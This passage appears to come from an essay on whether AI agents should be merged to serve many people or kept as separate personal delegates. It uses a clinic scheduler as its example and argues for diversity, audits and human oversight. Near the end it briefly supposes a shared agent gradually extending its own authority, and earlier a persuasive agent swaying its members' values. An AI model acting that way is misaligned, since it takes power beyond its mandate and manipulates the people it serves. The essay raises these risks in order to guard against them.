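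People also learn by living differently. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that there should be "different experiments of living", because people are fallible and can't know in advance which ways of life are best. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a similar argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most will be mistaken, but a few may be advances, as the first calls to abolish slavery were. A merged agent could allow such experiments if its members wanted them. But people with an unusual view would need its permission to act on it, whereas people with their own delegates and resources could try it without asking.

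The people in power may learn less too. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that they might think better about their own values if they had to deal with equals who disagreed with them. But having more independent powers also makes it more likely that one of them will do something catastrophic. A merger could reduce that risk, but so could a government that enforced a few strict prohibitions.

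A compromise also becomes outdated. If property owners had built a merged agent in 1700 from their own goals, it might still be protecting slavery. *Convergence and Compromise* compares moral reflection to a long walk in which people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Agreement today is therefore weak evidence that people would still agree after much more thought. The builders could let the agent's goal change as its members changed their minds, but a very persuasive agent could influence those changes. The builders would also have to decide how much weight to give people who weren't yet born.

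### Sharing some agents and keeping others

The reader who wanted AI to serve the aggregate eventually guessed that a mixed approach was probably best. Others have reached similar conclusions. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that even well-behaved agents can together cause harm when they share limited resources, so people need to design institutions for them. R Street's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* warns against imposing one all-purpose morality on every AI and recommends policies that keep models as diverse as possible.

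The clinic could combine the two. One scheduling agent could control the calendar, because only one patient can have each appointment. It would set the date of Ana's operation but would not decide whether she should have it. Each patient's own delegate would supply the medical facts, check the result and appeal to a human if the scheduler had overlooked something. The scheduler would need evidence, such as a doctor's letter, because every delegate would have a reason to exaggerate.

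That boundary matters because other patients have a legitimate interest in the calendar, but not in what Ana consents to. Shared agents are most useful where people depend on the same limited resource and can quickly see when something has gone wrong. They are a poor choice for decisions about one person's life, or for questions on which people's values differ so much that any shared answer would go against someone's values.

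Moral public goods are a harder case because funding them requires compulsion. A shared agent could collect taxes and spend them on what people voted for, but it would then have power over everyone. Separate delegates could audit it, and an elected legislature could set its budget and replace it.

Many narrow agents could still act as one broad agent. If one company ran the clinic's scheduler, the parking system and the tax office on the same model and let them share records, the company would know a great deal about everyone and control much of what they needed. Different organisations should therefore run these agents, on different models where possible. People would also have to decide which matters to give to a shared agent, and review that decision regularly, because an agent that could extend its own authority might gradually take over the rest.
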